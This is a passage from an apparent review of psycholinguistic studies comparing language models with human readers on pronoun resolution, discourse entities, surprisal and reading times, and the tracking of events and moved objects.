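| After a full stop | 59% | 66% |
| After "because" | 63% | 42% |
| After "and as a result" | 31% | 47% |

After a full stop, GPT-2's preference went in the opposite direction from people's. Upadhye and colleagues concluded that the models' predictions mostly didn't resemble people's. In the "because" row, the two kinds of verb differ by 21 points in the same direction as for people, but the bias is weak. In an earlier experiment, people mentioned the subject 85% of the time after "because" with verbs like "aggravated".

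They also compared "The man jogged to the woman" with "The man handed a gift to the woman". The grammar is similar, but somebody who has just received a gift is likely to do something with it. People continued with the man 84% of the time after the jogging sentence and 51% after the gift sentence. GPT-2 did so 63% and 54% of the time.

Davis and van Schijndel found, in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, that verb biases influence which person a model refers to. These biases also affect how people process a sentence's syntax, but they had no such effect in the models. A model that used one representation of the event for both reference and syntax should have shown both effects.

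Later models came closer to people, at least after "because". *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT completed sentences like "Gary feared Anna because" with a pronoun for Anna 95% of the time, and did so less often after "scared". But Lam and colleagues found that such results depend heavily on the kind of prompt. For Qwen2.5-32B, the verb had no effect on who would be mentioned next with any of four kinds of prompt. Llama-3.1-8B showed the human pattern with yes-or-no questions and the reverse when it was asked to pick a name or continue the story. People in these experiments continue the story, but that task gave the least human-like results overall. Lam and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions has made their continuations less varied.

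Models also differ from people when a sentence doesn't make clear what a pronoun refers to. *Correct-Detect* (2025) compared clear sentences with ambiguous ones and found that ambiguity changed the consistency of people's answers about four times as much as it changed the consistency of models' answers.

### Things that a sentence doesn't introduce

In discourse representation theory, "it" can't refer to a donkey introduced only in "Pedro doesn't own a donkey". Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 follow this kind of restriction. In one example, Michael either baked a cake or didn't. They compared the probability of the continuation "and it was the best thing at the picnic" with that of "and it's not a big deal", which makes sense either way. If a model follows the restriction, the first continuation should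 be more probable relative to the second when Michael baked a cake than when he didn't.

The model did so for nearly all the sentences with "didn't", and also for those in which Michael only wants to bake a cake or fails to. But a model could do this without representing any cake, if it had learned that "it" often has no referent after a negation. Schuster and Linzen therefore wrote texts that mention two things, such as "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". The model had to assign a higher probability to a continuation about the dog than to the same continuation about the cat. Each text had four versions, which varied which animal John owns and which clause comes first.

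People almost always chose correctly. *LIEDER* (2024), a follow-up study, reports that GPT-3 got all four versions right only slightly more than half the time. The smallest GPT-2 model preferred the same animal in all four versions of more than half the texts, so it was ignoring which animal John owned. GPT-3 did this in only 7% of the texts.

When GPT-3 wrote its own continuations, about 21% referred to something the text hadn't introduced. In one example, Chris manages to knit a hat but fails to knit a bag, and GPT-3 goes on to describe the bag. Schuster and Linzen count this as a mistake, but a failed attempt can leave a partly knitted bag to describe. They also didn't collect people's continuations for comparison.

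In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave harder tests to people, Llama 3 models with up to eight billion parameters, and two older OpenAI models. "It was away on the meadow" makes sense after "The farmer owned a cow" but not after "The farmer didn't own a cow". It also makes sense after "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow", because the two negations cancel out. All the models handled the single negation correctly, but both eight-billion-parameter models assigned the continuation a higher probability after one negation than after two.

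When Zhu and colleagues then put "in fact" at the start of the continuation, most of the models correctly favoured the double negation over the single one. But all of them gave the continuation a higher probability when the farmer had no cow than when he had one. Adding the phrase did not change people's preferences. "In fact" often follows a denial, so the models were probably responding to words that tend to occur together. They made a similar mistake with "either". They accepted "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" but were near chance on the same sentence without "either", although removing the word does not change the meaning.

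These results are evidence that language models, at least those of this size, don't keep a reliable record of what exists in the text. Zhu and colleagues couldn't test the leading closed models of the time because the companies didn't give access to the word probabilities the test requires.

### Surprisal and reading time

Researchers use surprisal as a language model's counterpart to reading time, because people tend to take longer to read words with higher surprisal. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of three bits.

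Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference during Sentence Comprehension*, measured how well surprisal predicts reading time with a regression of roughly this form:

$$\text{reading time} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{position} + \beta_2\,\text{length} + \beta_3\,\text{frequency} + \beta_4\,\text{surprisal} + \text{error}$$

The researchers fitted a statistical model of reading times with and without surprisal, then compared how well the two versions predicted held-out reading times. The improvement measures how much surprisal adds to predictions based on simpler properties of the word.

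For a while, language models that were better at predicting words also predicted human reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that this trend has reversed, and that further improvements in word prediction now worsen the fit to human reading. They argue that current models predict words much better than people can because they were trained on far more text than people read, remember more of it, and have better short-term memory for the current text. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the best fit comes from models that behave as if they only counted short sequences of words.

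*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models underestimate how long people take to read names. This matters for research on reference because a large model may easily predict a character's name where a human reader has to think about who the character is.

### Hiding who is who

Kajikawa and colleagues used GPT-2, whose surprisal usually fits English reading times better than that of larger models. They varied how much of the preceding text it could use, from one token to 1,023, and compared its surprisal with four large collections of reading times. The fit was fairly good with contexts of two to four tokens, often worse with slightly longer ones, and best with roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens.

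To find out why distant text helps, the researchers removed information about who and what it referred to. They used a program to find every person or thing that a text mentions more than once, then replaced these mentions with pronouns. In one story, a tall buffalo hunter walks into a bar and everybody leaves except a man called Blue Throat. In the altered version, both men are "he". GPT-2 read the altered text but still had to predict each original word. The reading times came from people who had read the original story.

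Any such change makes a text stranger, which could by itself worsen GPT-2's predictions, so Kajikawa and colleagues added a baseline in which they replaced people and things mentioned only once. This changed about as many tokens (21,640, compared with 22,695) but left the repeated mentions intact.

When GPT-2 had the longest context, hiding the repeated mentions removed between 16.5% and 42.4% of what surprisal added to the prediction of reading times, depending on the collection and the measure of reading time. The baseline usually removed less, except in a collection of very short passages, averaging 60 tokens, where both changes removed about the same amount. When GPT-2 could use only about ten tokens or fewer, neither change had much effect.

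Kajikawa and colleagues infer that GPT-2 tracks entities much as readers do, though they add that the result doesn't show that both build the same kind of representation. The baseline doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Once a text has mentioned a buffalo hunter, the words "buffalo" and "hunter" are more likely to appear again, and a model can learn this without representing that they refer to the same man. Readers may also read a repeated word faster just because they saw it recently. Replacing repeated mentions removes these earlier words, while replacing things mentioned once removes few words that would have been useful later. A better baseline would keep the repeated words but make them refer to different people, for example by introducing a second hunter.

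The study also provides little evidence about pronouns. Kajikawa and colleagues report that a long context helped to predict reading times for nouns, numerals, verbs, auxiliaries and prepositions, but they do not list pronouns.

### Topic, distance and time

Zhang and colleagues measured surprisal on passages that psychologists had written for experiments. In one, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, drives home for a tool and comes back. Later he feels foolish for having kicked "the metal furniture". The drive takes ten minutes in one version and two hours in the other. If a model responds like a human reader, "the metal furniture" should have a higher surprisal after the longer drive. The researchers also asked each model which piece of metal furniture the mechanic had kicked.

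They tested six such factors on five models: GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-24B. The table lists the models whose results went in the same direction as those of human readers.

| Easier for people when | Surprisal | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| The title puts the antecedent in focus | All five | GPT-2-XL |
| The antecedent is about 6 sentences back, not 15 | All five | GPT-2-XL, others partly |
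| The character has stayed nearby | All but Pythia-12B | Weak or none |
| Little time has passed | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Weak or none |
| The antecedent is typical of its kind (a chair, not a stool) | GPT-2-XL | Llama-3.1-8B, with low accuracy |
| The text mentions no similar object, such as a desk | GPT-2-XL | Weak or none |

Each experiment used only 16 or 19 texts, so Zhang and colleagues report trends without significance tests. They chose not to treat repeated runs of a model as separate participants because they doubted that runs differ in the ways that people do. They also rescaled the surprisals for each text, setting the lowest of its four versions to 0 and the highest to 1, so a difference of 0.01 bits can look as large as a difference of 3 bits.

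The order of the versions by surprisal is still informative. Each experiment combined two factors, which gives an easiest version, a hardest one and two in between. If a model's surprisal were unrelated to the design, it would have a one-in-twelve chance of being lowest for the easiest version and highest for the hardest. Four of the five models showed this pattern for topic and sentence distance, which is unlikely to be chance. Only two showed it for spatial distance and elapsed time, which is weaker evidence, especially as the models were tested on the same 19 texts and were probably trained on similar data. None showed it for the last two factors in the table.

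Zhang and colleagues suggest that all three kinds of distance may work through a preference for recent text. This could explain the effect of sentence distance but not that of elapsed time, because the chair is about 15 sentences back however long the drive takes. A more likely explanation is that writers seldom return to an object once the story has moved on. Anderson's students mentioned the projectionist less after a long time shift, and a model trained on many stories could learn the same pattern. Surprisal would then reflect how unlikely a mention of "the metal furniture" is, while the model might have no trouble identifying what the phrase refers to. The questions test identification more directly, and the effects of time and place on the answers were weak or absent.

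The models differ more clearly from people in showing no effect of similar objects. Theories of cue-based retrieval predict that a desk makes the chair harder to find, because both match the cue "furniture". Zhang and colleagues note that current models have no explicit mechanism for such competition. Attention could still produce it, because the attention weights add up to one, so any weight on the desk leaves less for the chair.

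These experiments on place, time and similarity all used noun phrases like "the metal furniture", not pronouns. A noun phrase helps identify its referent, whereas a reader who meets "it" has to rely almost entirely on the earlier text. It is still unknown whether these models would be more sensitive to the situation if the texts used pronouns.

### Events that haven't finished

A situation model should also represent whether an event is over. The washing is unfinished in "Rob was washing the dishes" but finished in "Rob washed the dishes." If a loud noise follows several sentences later, people are more likely to think the dishes caused it if they read the first version.

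de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, gave 16 such stories to seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The models were also more likely to blame the dishes when Rob was still washing them, but most did so less often than people. The larger models came closer. When Rob had finished, about a third of people still blamed the dishes, and the models did so much less.

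A simpler test produced a bigger gap. If Lena "was running" downstairs, she may not have got there yet. In 71% of cases, people accepted that she was not downstairs, while the models did so in only 18% on average. When Lena "ran" downstairs, people and models both accepted in 88% of cases that she was downstairs. The models still did badly on "was running" when de Langis and colleagues removed the rest of the story, so their answers can't be fully explained by the fact that Lena would probably have arrived by the end. The models seem to have treated both verb forms as describing a completed event, which is the usual case in narratives.

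The researchers also asked the models to fill in the missing letters of a word that could be one from the washing sentence. The models chose the word from that sentence about a third less often at the end of the story than right after the sentence. De Langis and colleagues argue that language models with human-like situation models would have kept the unfinished event in focus. That inference is weaker, because a transformer can look up the earlier sentence when a question requires it and so has less need than a person to keep the event in focus.

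### Moved objects and human limits

This difference in memory also affects Drożdż and Heilbron's comparison of models with 48 people. Their stories have several levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects moving among four places. People completed the first four levels. In the explicit version, they typed where an object had ended up. In the implicit version, they chose between two continuations, such as Dora taking a photo out of the bag or out of the drawer.

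| Level | Explicit, people | Implicit, people |
|---|---|---|
| One object, one place | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Three objects, three places | 65.0% | 76.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B stayed close to 100% at every level in both versions.

More complex stories are also longer, so people might do worse on them simply because they forget what happened early on. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron asked about objects that appear at different points in a story. In a story about a pen, a coin and a wallet, the question could be about the pen, which appears first, or the wallet, which appears last. If forgetting were the problem, people should have done better on the wallet. The object's position had no reliable effect, but each additional level of complexity cut the odds of a correct answer by about 40%. People's difficulty therefore seems to come from how much they have to keep track of.

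The models don't seem to rely on where objects such as keys are usually kept, since they did about as well when nonsense words replaced the objects' names, such as "kel" for "key". This was true even though the models assigned those stories probabilities at least 10<sup>17</sup> times lower.

In some of the printed examples of the implicit version, however, the wrong continuation takes the object out of a container that the story never mentioned, so a model could reject it just by preferring words that have already occurred. This weakness matters for the finding that a model with 410 million parameters does as well as people, which comes from the implicit version. It matters less for the largest models, which also did well in the explicit version, where they had to name the place themselves. Training to follow instructions made a large difference to explicit scores, raising one OLMo 2 model's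 by 52 points, but it did not improve implicit scores.

Oh and Linzen want language models to explain human reading, so for them the largest models' near-perfect scores count against a match with people, because a model with superhuman memory is a poor model of a reader. But the scores don't rule out that the models build situation models, since nothing in the definition of a situation model requires it to fail at three objects. People also had to answer from memory, while the models could attend to every word of the story.

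People did worse as the number of things in the story grew, even though each question was about only one of them, as one would expect if they were trying to keep track of the whole situation. The number of things should matter less to a model that looks up one object after the question appears. The largest models' flat scores fit this kind of retrieval, but they fit equally well with a model that updates a record of the situation without errors as it reads. Smaller models did worse as complexity increased. The OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters lost 18 points, and the one with 13 billion lost 7.

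The kinds of mistakes people and models make would be more informative than their error rates. A reader who misses an update should think the object is still in its old place, while a reader who confuses two objects should think it is where the other one went. Drożdż and Heilbron compared only error rates, because the implicit version allows just one wrong answer and the explicit answers were hard to group.
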